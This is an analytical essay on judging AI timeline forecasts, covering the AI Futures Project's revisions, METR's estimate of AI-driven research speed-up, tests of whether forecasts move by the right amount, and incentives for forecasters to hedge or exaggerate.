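Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three methods agreed. One extrapolates METR's time horizons, another the leading AI company's revenue, and the third "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Lifland and colleagues give a simplified version of the uplift method. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x and the level needed for Automated Coder at 20x, and assumed that the excess over 1x doubles every five months. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. If the excess doubles every 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, Automated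 Coder would arrive in November 2027.

The three methods are far from independent. Kokotajlo guessed the inputs for all of them, and for the uplift doubling time he partly deferred to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. The methods also use the same projection of computing power and software progress, so if that projection is too fast, all three dates will be too early. They differ mainly in how they estimate the level of capability Automated Coder requires.

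Averaging three equally good methods with independent errors would reduce the standard deviation by 42%. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the reduction would be only 7%. The true correlation is unknown, but "slightly more confident" seems about right.

### The surprise of November 2026

Less than three months later, the evaluators at METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. They would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive of their August model forecasts, Kokotajlo's, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

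All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Halstead and Lifland had moved their dates later to account for unknown factors, but on this evidence those factors seem to have sped up progress.

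The team updated its model by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is a standard way to use new evidence, but here it relies entirely on simulated futures that the team had considered very unlikely. A large surprise is also evidence that the model is wrong, which is normally a reason to widen the forecast. The team looked for the error but reached no strong conclusion.

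It also used several simpler methods, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. As in August, this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because at least two of the methods rely on AI company staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts METR's findings, which he had at first largely endorsed. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported speed-ups of up to 12x. Tadepalli calculates that if the true speed-up were even 7x, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best models, which he finds implausible. Answers to a survey at OpenAI imply a speed-up of about 1.3x. He also thinks Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain some of the acceleration. Above all, METR's evidence concerns the automation of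 AI research. People with long timelines often accept that this may come soon but expect a shortage of data from other fields to delay superintelligence, and the report contains no evidence against that view.

Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and thinks many people should have updated months earlier on what the companies were saying about their own progress.

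These writers had all read the same report, so private information is unlikely to explain much of their disagreement, which is when Ord recommends breadth. But his advice doesn't settle how much weight a reader should give each of them. Suppose a reader thinks the chance of AI that automates all white-collar work before 2028 is 50% if the AI Futures Project's reasoning is sound (the middle of the team's range) and 5% if it isn't. The reader's overall forecast should then be about 16% if they give the reasoning a one-in-four chance of being sound, and about 39% if they give it a three-in-four chance. To choose between these figures, the reader has to judge whether automated AI research would quickly produce AI that is just as good at everything else.

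## How can a wide long-range forecast be tested before its date arrives?

A single outcome can't show whether a forecaster's range had the right width. An honest forecaster's 80% intervals contain the outcome 80% of the time, while intervals half as wide as they should be contain it 48% of the time. If a reader starts out thinking a forecaster is equally likely to be either kind, an outcome inside the interval raises the chance that the forecaster is honest from 50% to only 62.5%, and an outcome outside it lowers the chance to 28%. For Omar, whose range runs to 2060, even this weak evidence may take more than thirty years to arrive, too late for anyone to use the forecast. But forecasters usually revise their forecasts several times before the date arrives, and those revisions are also evidence.

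### How much should a probability move?

A rational forecaster can't expect to revise a probability up or down on average. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 but expects to say 60% next year already has reason to say 60% now.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use this to work out how large revisions should be. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a probability p, and they measure uncertainty by p(1 − p). If the probability changes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

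(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The average value of q is p, so the right side averages zero. Over any period, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

A probability of 50% has an uncertainty of 0.25, which falls to zero once the answer is known. The squared changes in the forecast should therefore add up to 0.25 on average, however the news arrives. If it comes all at once, the forecast jumps to 100% or 0%, a squared change of 0.5² = 0.25. Suppose instead the forecast first moves to 75%. If the event then happens, the total is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, and if it doesn't, the total is 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625. The first case should occur three times in four, which again gives an average of 0.25.

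Overconfident forecasters' probabilities move more than their stated uncertainty implies, and overcautious forecasters' probabilities move less. If events given a 90% chance happen only 60% of the time, the squared change from the forecast to the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) averages 0.33, while a 90% forecast implies 0.09. If events given a 60% chance happen 90% of the time, the average is 0.18, while a 60% forecast implies 0.24.

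Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved a lot on one question also tended to move a lot on others, which suggests a lasting habit.

Like a calibration test, this test is easy to pass without knowing anything. Someone who says 50% until the day the answer is known passes with a movement of exactly 0.25. The test can show that forecasters are too sure or not sure enough, but not that they are well informed.

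A single question is also weak evidence. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has a movement above 2.07 at most one time in twenty, and their numerical work suggests the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. A forecaster could swing between 30% and 70% seven times without reaching the lower figure. There is no cutoff for too little movement. Suppose a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and each day of a long campaign carries the same small risk. If he wins, a rational forecaster's probability will have risen from 50% in steps so small that their squares add up to almost nothing. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin want a total movement of at least 3 before relying on their main statistical test. That takes about twelve questions that start at 50% and run until they are resolved.

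### From probabilities to dates

Unlike probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, dates have no fixed scale. Augenblick and Rabin show that if a forecaster publishes only a best guess, any series of revisions could be rational, because a tiny chance of an extremely distant date might explain it. The forecast's stated width provides a scale for judging the revisions. If the best guess is the mean of the forecaster's distribution, the squared revisions up to the event should add up, on average, to the variance of the first forecast.

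For example, treat Ruth's two-year range and Omar's 33-year range as 80% intervals of normal distributions. Her standard deviation is about 0.8 years and his is about 13, so her squared revisions should total about 0.6 and his about 166. If each moves their best guess by five years, that revision adds 25 to each total, which is 15% of the total expected for Omar and about forty times the total expected for Ruth. Large revisions alone are no reason to mark Omar down, since his wide range implied that he would make them.

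However, a wide range does little to excuse a long run of revisions in the same direction. The test squares each revision before adding it to the total, so four moves of five years add 100, while one move of twenty years adds 400. A steady slide therefore looks better on this test than a sudden jump. But a forecaster who has already moved the date earlier three times has reason to ask whether the next news will also favor an earlier date, and to move in advance. Repeated moves in one direction suggest that the median is biased, even when the range is wide.

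A good forecast can drift towards later dates. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 2% chance of arriving each year, so the expected wait is 50 years. After a year without it, the expected wait is still 50 years, so the expected date has moved one year later. If the milestone had arrived, the date would have moved 49 years earlier. The average change, weighted by probability, is zero (0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 49 = 0). AGI hasn't arrived, so a forecaster who learned nothing else should have moved the expected date slightly later every year. Repeated moves to earlier dates are therefore more surprising.

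Most published AI timelines give medians, and this rule holds only roughly for medians. It is safer to ask forecasters for the probability of arrival by a fixed year, and to ask the same question again later.

### How AI timelines have moved

According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, the mean estimate on Metaculus of the time until AGI fell from 50 years to five in four years, so the expected date moved about 41 years earlier. If it moved in four equal steps, the squared revisions would total about 420, which a standard deviation of 20 years would justify. A forecast centered fifty years away could easily have been that wide, so the size of the change isn't strong evidence against the forecasters. It is harder to explain why a rational forecaster would have moved so far in one direction.

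But the Metaculus forecast combines many people's predictions, so new members can move its average even if nobody changes their mind. 80,000 Hours also suspects that the site attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. The question's definition is also awkward, because it requires general robotic skill but not the ability to carry out long projects or make scientific discoveries. The slide has since partly reversed, and in February 2026 the median was 2033, two years later than a year earlier.

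The AI Futures Project provides the best history of individual forecasts, listing Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past medians for AGI. The last row of the table applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
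| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The squares of all Lifland's revisions since 2021, including some that fall between the rows, total about 270. His 2021 forecast was roughly a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. The smallest variance of any distribution that fits those figures is about 450, so his range was wide enough for his later revisions. Still, his first five revisions all moved the date earlier, by 29 years in total. He recalls discounting short timelines in 2021 because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards them.

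Kokotajlo's squared revisions since 2021 total only about 10, and by April 2026 his median was back to its 2021 value. He had made his large revisions earlier. The AI Futures Project infers from his Metaculus answers that his median was about 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, and by November 2020 he gave a 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030. His steadiness since 2021 doesn't show that he was right that year, because someone who ignored all the news would have been just as steady.

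Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts later during 2025, Kokotajlo because he was persuaded that AI would still be far from doing real programming work when it scored high on benchmarks, and Lifland because he corrected errors in the group's model. In early 2026 coding agents improved faster than they had expected, and both moved their forecasts earlier again. The November estimate of how much AI is speeding up research led them to move earlier still, to 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. According to Lifland and colleagues, even Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of one before 2029 in August. The reversals are mild evidence against a lasting bias, since forecasters whose dates were always too late would keep moving them earlier.

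Readers can follow such a history only if they compare the same statistic each time. The AI Futures Project complains that several newspapers compared the most likely year in its old forecast, 2027, with the later median in its newer model, which misrepresented how far its views had moved. In a right-skewed forecast, the most likely year comes before the median, so comparing the two can suggest a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed.

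All these series also respond to the same events. If AGI arrives in 2028, everyone who gave a much later date in 2021 will have had to move that date earlier, including people who reasoned well from what they knew. The forecasts from Metaculus, Kokotajlo and Lifland all moved in the same direction, but this is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, avoids the problem with medians by giving probabilities for a fixed deadline. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, because progress that year had been steady rather than explosive. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised it to about 26%. The squared changes add up to 0.10² + 0.11² = 0.022, yet his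 uncertainty, p(1 − p), was about 0.19 both before and after. If he did this on every question, he would be overreacting to news, but this is only one question, and the total so far is about an eighth of what he should expect by 2029.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked LEAP's panel twice, in mid-2025 and nine months later, where AI's impact would fall on Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale" by 2040. Credit cards are at level 7 on this scale, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

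Individual panelists moved much more than the averages. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level, so the average squared revision was at least 0.26. The experts' combined forecast has a variance of roughly 1.3, some of which is disagreement between them. In nine months, panelists therefore made about a fifth or more of the total squared revision that their uncertainty implied, with over thirteen years left to run. Much of this movement was probably noise, since people moved in both directions and few would give exactly the same answer twice even if their views hadn't changed. The rise in the averages is more likely to reflect real news, but one shift isn't enough to show that the forecasts were biased.

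### Does short-run accuracy help with the long run?

Another test is to grade the same forecaster on questions that can be answered sooner. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered questions about both the next few years and the rest of the century. Once the first questions had answers, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants didn't share a distinctive view of long-run risk, so a reader can't settle that argument by siding with them.

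Track records can still be useful. Researchers compared short-run accuracy with opinions about long-run risk, because nobody can yet measure accuracy about 2100. If the true risk is in the middle of the range of opinion, and the best short-run forecasters are also the best long-run ones, the correlation between accuracy and opinion could still be zero, because some weaker forecasters would be too worried and others too calm. Scores from 38 questions are also noisy, which pushes any correlation towards zero. The tournament's most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. But educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so a short-run record can at least separate careful forecasters from casual ones.

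Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a similar result for timelines in the AI Digest survey. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected them later. The second group scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). One reason is that people who expect a long timeline may still expect fast progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades partly because he thinks benchmark scores are a poor measure of progress towards it. A year of rapidly rising scores is therefore little evidence against his forecast.

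A short-run record may be more useful for judging the width of someone's ranges than for judging their central date. If a person's 80% intervals for next year contain the outcome only half the time, a reader has good reason to widen that person's interval for AGI, wherever its center is. It is less safe to assume that someone whose ranges are wide enough in the short run will also make them wide enough over decades. The American economists' ranges were wide enough a few months ahead but too narrow for growth two years ahead.

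The tournament's next set of answers will come in 2030. On one question, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. Early tests of a long timeline are often lopsided like this, because both sides agree that the event probably won't happen soon.

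### What would narrow the range?

Readers can also check whether a forecaster gives wider ranges for hard questions than for easy ones. Someone who gives a 30-year range for every milestone, including those that current models have nearly reached, is probably choosing that width out of habit. Kokotajlo's 80% interval is far longer for superintelligence than for Automated Coder, so he does adjust his ranges to the question.

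Only outcomes can show whether the widths differ by the right amount from question to question. In the AI Digest survey, the 80% intervals contained the result far more often for software repairs than for company revenue. If forecasters had allowed properly for the difficulty of each question, those rates would tend to be closer. But each question had only one outcome, so the gap could also be luck.

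A forecaster with a wide range should be able to name observations that would narrow it. The value of such a checkpoint can be calculated from how far each result would move the forecast. In August 2025 Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that by the start of 2028 AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. He thought full automation of AI research by 2029 was unlikely without this. Suppose his overall 15% chance of full automation by 2029 would rise to 45% if AI passed the checkpoint and fall to 5% if it didn't. The expected squared change in his forecast is 0.25 × 0.30² + 0.75 × 0.10² = 0.03. His uncertainty, measured as variance, was 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, so the checkpoint would remove about 24% of it on average. If the two figures were 18% and 14%, it would remove only about 0.2%. The figures for passing and failing are invented, but forecasters could publish real ones with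 their checkpoints.

*AI 2027* is the most detailed published set of checkpoints for a short timeline. The AI Futures Project says its method is to write down a concrete path, wait, measure how fast reality is moving along it, and adjust the forecast. In February 2026, it estimated that progress was moving at 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July it raised that estimate to about 75%. Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90% in August.

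The pace can be converted into dates. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI advancing from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. This takeoff starts about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would start after 32 months, in December 2027, and at 90%, after 23 months, in March 2027. In February the group also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved its forecast for the start to mid-2028.

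The grade depends heavily on how the graders combine the results. By August 2025, models from OpenAI and its rivals had gained only 2.5 of the 13 points that the scenario predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while OpenAI's revenue rate was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The February figure of 65% gives each category of prediction equal weight. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, because seven of them concern computing power. Progress on METR's time horizon was at 104% of the predicted pace if the graders used the curve from the group's model, and 66% if they used the curve the group originally published, which contained an error.

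The scenario gives no ranges, so these checkpoints can't test the width of the forecasts behind it. It could have made that test possible by including an 80% interval for the pace of progress, such as 50% to 120% of the pace it describes.

By November, the speed-up that AI gives to its own development was five months ahead of the scenario, if METR's estimates are right. In February the group had graded AI's help with research as behind schedule. More of the scenario's predictions can be checked at the end of 2026. By then it has the leading company earning $55 billion a year and worth $2.5 trillion, with AI making research on AI software 1.9 times as fast. In February its authors warned that even these results would probably not make anyone highly confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

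## When is a wide range only a way to avoid being wrong?

Forecasters who publish checkpoints let readers catch their mistakes early. Most people who talk publicly about AI timelines publish none, and nobody grades what they say. But they usually still want attention from their audience or a reputation for good judgment, and the forecast that gets it may not be the one they believe.

Omar's range for when AI will automate programming is 2027 to 2060, so he will be right if it happens in 2031 and not yet wrong if it hasn't happened by 2055. Ruth's range of 2029 to 2031 could embarrass her by 2032, but if the milestone arrives in 2030, people will remember that she predicted it. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (2015) points out that the most accurate forecaster gets a disproportionate share of public attention. Coming first is therefore worth much more than coming second, which tempts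 forecasters to exaggerate.

### What reputation and contests reward

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models both temptations. Suppose the consensus date for a milestone is 2050, and a forecaster, Mei, has private evidence pointing to 2030. If the two are equally reliable, her honest forecast is 2040, halfway between them.

Mei also wants to seem well informed. If she says 2040, readers who assume she is honest will infer that her evidence pointed to 2030, and will later judge her by how close that date was to the actual one. But Mei expects the milestone in 2040, so she would rather they think her evidence pointed to 2040. She therefore says 2045, which is what an honest person with evidence for 2040 would say.

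In a contest where the forecasters closest to the truth share a prize, Mei does better to move her forecast away from the consensus. Most of her rivals are near the consensus, so if the truth is far from it, she shares the prize with fewer people.

| Mei's aim | Date she publishes |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2040 |
| Reputation, with readers who take her at face value | 2045 |
| Winning a contest with very many entrants | About 2038 |

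Readers who know about the reputational temptation will stop taking forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that forecasters then can't convey everything they know. In one stable outcome, Mei says only "sooner than the consensus" or "later". If the consensus has a standard deviation of 20 years, "sooner" should lead readers to estimate about 2039, whether her evidence pointed to 2030 or 2049. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2002) reaches a similar result in a more general model, where experts can credibly convey the direction of their evidence but not its strength. Much public commentary on AI is similar, with one camp saying "soon" and the other "not soon".

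These models are about best guesses, so they apply to the width of a range only by analogy. They also assume that forecasters don't know their own ability. Forecasters who do have a reason to exaggerate how far they are from the consensus, because well-informed people's forecasts tend to be further from it. The data that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite fit exaggeration better than caution. Forecasters report their honest best guesses if readers commit in advance to judging them by the size of their errors, as they would with a public scoring rule.

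But a wish for attention can't be the only reason for narrow ranges. The Survey of Professional Forecasters keeps its economists' individual forecasts anonymous, and their long-range forecasts of growth were still too narrow.

Extreme forecasts can win even under a proper scoring rule. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine someone in 2023 forecasting American politics in 2025 who considers the presidential election a coin toss. A calibrated forecaster would allow for both winners in every answer, while a gambler would pick one and answer every question as if that candidate had already won.

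Suppose 100 questions depend on an evenly matched election, and each has a 90% chance of a "yes" if one candidate wins and 10% if the other does. A calibrated forecaster says 50% on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A gambler picks a winner and forecasts 90% or 10% on every question accordingly, averaging 0.09 if the pick is right and 0.73 if it is wrong. The gambler's expected score is much worse, at 0.41, but the gambler still beats the calibrated forecaster half the time. If two gamblers pick different candidates, one of them will almost certainly come first.

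AI forecasts are linked because benchmark scores, revenue and automation all depend on how fast AI improves. A reader who picks whoever did best last year may therefore be picking someone who made a risky guess about that speed and got lucky.

### Do listeners dislike wide ranges?

Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, describe an experiment in which people compared two estimates, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300, of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Although the respondents knew that the answer was 159, which only the wide range contained, 90% of them preferred the narrow one.

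Their preference was reasonable. If both estimates were 80% intervals, the interval score would be 10 + 10 × 9 = 100 for the narrow one and 250 for the wide one, and lower is better. But listeners don't forgive every narrow range that misses. Yaniv and Foster think people judge an error relative to the width of the range. The midpoints of "120 to 140" and "130 to 132" are about equally far from 159, but that error is about 1.5 times the width of the first range and 14 times the width of the second.

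Listeners can reward an informative answer as soon as they hear it, but they can reward an accurate one only once they know the truth, which may take decades for AI timelines. By giving a wide range, Omar therefore gives up attention now for credit he may never receive. The best argument that a wide range is a sign of honesty is that he has little reason to do this unless he believes his range.

Forecasters may lose little credibility by giving a range. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons ran 11 studies with 4,806 people for *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). Participants rated advisers who said they were "not sure" below confident ones, but they didn't mark advisers down for giving a range or a probability. When they had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to choose the one whose advice was uncertain. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice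 Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was that people disliked confident-seeming advisers adding "probably".

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, report 12 further studies with 17,615 people. Participants made their own predictions, mostly about sports, and then saw those of an adviser or a statistical model. In 11 of the studies, they followed the advice at least slightly more often when it came with an interval. The last study, in which an adviser might guess that 56 out of 100 people preferred politics to sports, also varied the width of the interval.

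| What the adviser gave | How often participants chose the adviser's guess over their own |
|---|---|
| Best guess only | 34.8% |
| Best guess and a 75% interval, such as 50 to 62 | 40.6% |
| Best guess and a 95% interval, such as 46 to 66 | 40.8% |

Listeners didn't think less of the adviser for giving the wider interval. But both intervals imply a standard deviation of about five, so they express almost the same belief. The study therefore doesn't show that listeners would accept an adviser who was really less certain. Gaertig and Simmons limit their conclusion to "reasonably-sized" intervals, and they cite earlier studies in which people preferred overconfident advisers when accuracy was hard to check.

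The gain in this last study came from participants whose own guess fell outside the adviser's interval, which gave them a reason to think they were wrong. Omar's 33-year range contains almost everyone's guess, so it would change few minds. A forecaster probably loses little by giving a modest range, but probably loses something by giving a range of several decades when the audience wants a date.

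### When humility is popular

Some audiences prefer wide ranges. Piper respects people who emphasize a wide range of possibilities, Carlini tells his readers to have wide error bars, and Ord calls a broad distribution the correct response to expert disagreement. A forecaster can win the approval of readers like these by giving a wide range, whatever the forecaster privately believes.

Bayes' rule shows how much this weakens the evidence:

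odds of a good forecaster after seeing a wide range = odds before × (share of good forecasters with wide ranges ÷ share of poor forecasters with wide ranges)

Suppose wide ranges are unpopular, and 60% of good forecasters and 20% of poor ones give them. A wide range then triples the odds that its author is good. Now suppose humility becomes fashionable and the shares rise to 70% and 55%. A wide range then raises the odds by only about a quarter. The table's last two columns assume that half of all forecasters are good.

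| Wide ranges are | Good forecasters with wide ranges | Poor forecasters with wide ranges | Odds multiply by | Chance of a good forecaster after a wide range | After a narrow range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% | 33% |
| Popular | 70% | 55% | 1.27 | 56% | 40% |

These shares are invented, but there is reason to expect fashion to lower the ratio. Most good forecasters already gave wide ranges, so most of those who follow the fashion are poor forecasters. If 80% of poor forecasters adopted wide ranges, giving one would count slightly against a forecaster. A wide range is therefore better evidence when the forecaster gives it to a television host who wants a single year than when it appears in an essay for readers who admire humility.

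### A year in the title

A forecaster can also combine a bold date with a wide range. *AI 2027* has a year in its title, but its accompanying *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gives much wider forecasts for a "superhuman coder", a slightly harder milestone than Automated Coder.

| Forecaster | Median | Early end of range | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 | 2040 |
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 | After 2050 |
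| FutureSearch, a forecasting group | 2033 | 2027 | After 2050 |

In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, earlier than all three medians. According to the document, 2027 was one of the most likely years in every model-based forecast. But when a forecast covers decades, even its most likely year can be improbable. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz explains that he and four other FutureSearch forecasters expected the milestone later than their co-authors did.

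Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, explains why it is set in 2027 in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year, and because it would be "annoying to change". Alexander calls the scenario an "80th percentile fast scenario", so he thought events would probably go more slowly.

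The AI Futures Project can benefit from both the title of AI 2027 and the percentiles in its forecasts. If AI automates coding in 2027, the title will look prophetic, and if it takes until 2035, the group can point to its ranges. The group complained that several newspapers had portrayed it as confident about 2027, and it added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. It also acknowledged that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently, so it is partly understandable if readers remembered only the title.

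The title of *AI 2027* implies more confidence than its authors had. Nothing suggests that they published ranges wider than their beliefs, so this isn't hedging. They did publish the percentiles alongside the scenario, though, and a detailed story has to be set in some year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts that vague statements are more likely to be true but thinks detailed ones are still worth making. The percentiles are better read as the forecast, and the title as the name of one possible future.

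### "Nobody knows, so it will be fine"

A wide range can also lead people to the wrong conclusion about what to do. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander describes people who argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He says people did this for years with AI timelines, treating their ignorance of the date as a reason not to expect AI soon. He replies that when nobody knows the date, it sometimes turns out to be soon.

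Someone who hears Omar's "2027 to 2060" as "not for a long time" ignores the chance that the milestone arrives early in that range or before it. Suppose he gives it a 10% chance of arriving before 2027 and spreads the next 80% evenly over 33 years, or about 2.4% a year. The chance that it arrives before 2032 is then 10% + 5 × 2.4%, or about 22%. If his forecast is right-skewed, as most AI timelines are, the chance is higher.

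Alexander was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) that nobody can foresee AI's long-run effects, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely, and concludes that "we should take the plunge".

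Alexander asks readers to imagine astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. The chance that the aliens kill everyone isn't 1% just because someone can list a hundred things they might do. The possibilities needn't be equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by inventing more of them. An estimate based on history also depends on which cases we count. By Alexander's rough tally, none of a hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity, but each of about a dozen more intelligent successor species wiped out its predecessor.

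The fallacy is only part of Cowen's argument. He also thinks the stability of recent decades is ending anyway, so people will face radical uncertainty whether or not they slow AI down, and they may as well get AI's benefits. He supports AI safety work and has funded some. But this reasoning also depends on forecasts, including that the benefits can be immense and that international cooperation won't work. He seems much more confident in these forecasts than is consistent with his agnosticism.

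Alexander's advice to answer 50% when totally uncertain doesn't work for dates. Someone who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2045 would be certain that it won't arrive in between. Even a very ignorant forecaster has to decide how to spread the probability across the years.

### How to recognize hedging

Cowen calls existential risk from AI "a distant possibility". In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asks whether this means 33%, his own estimate, or 5%, or 1%. He suspects that such phrases let writers tell readers not to worry about a risk without seeming to dismiss it.

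Forecasters can also be vague out of modesty. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis (2023) gives the example of someone who guesses that there is a 12% chance of the UN declaring a famine in South Sudan this year, but who may prefer to say "pretty unlikely" because 12% sounds like a claim to be accurate to the nearest percent. Lewis recommends giving the precise number and saying separately how resilient it is, meaning how little it is likely to change with more evidence. Forecasters who are only being modest can do this, so if they refuse to give any number even on these terms, it is more likely that they are hedging.

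An honest forecaster's ranges should also vary with the question. Yaniv and Foster asked 44 students 42 general-knowledge questions and let them choose how coarse each answer would be, such as a century, a decade or a single year. Apart from answers that covered the entire scale, the students were right between 37% and 56% of the time at every level. If they had used the same level for every question, their success rate would have ranged from 5% at the finest level to 67% at the second coarsest. They evidently gave coarser answers when they knew less. Someone who chooses a width only for safety has no reason to adjust it to how much they know.

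Forecasters should also be able to say what could lead to an outcome at each end of their range. Lifland and colleagues do this in their August 2026 update. Lifland thinks a shortage of training data could delay Automated Coder, especially where AI-generated data is a poor substitute. On the early side, Halstead cites preliminary results suggesting that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts in research taste, roughly the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Readers can look for evidence on both points. His allowance for factors he can't name may be equally sensible, but readers couldn't distinguish it from hedging.

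The most direct test for strategic forecasts is to compare named surveys with anonymous ones, as Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest. Readers seldom have both kinds of answer from the same person, but they can sometimes see how a forecaster acts. According to the AI Futures Project's history of Kokotajlo's forecasts, he wrote in February 2024 that he expected to need some money within three years, because that was about when the probability he gave for AGI reached 50%.

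These signs matter more as wide ranges become more popular. In the example where humility is in fashion, a wide range raises the chance that a forecaster is good from 50% to only 56%. Suppose that, among forecasters with wide ranges, 60% of the good ones and 15% of the poor ones can give a specific reason for each end of their range. A forecaster who gives such reasons then has an 84% chance of being good. One who can't has a 37% chance, which is lower than the 50% before the reader saw the range.
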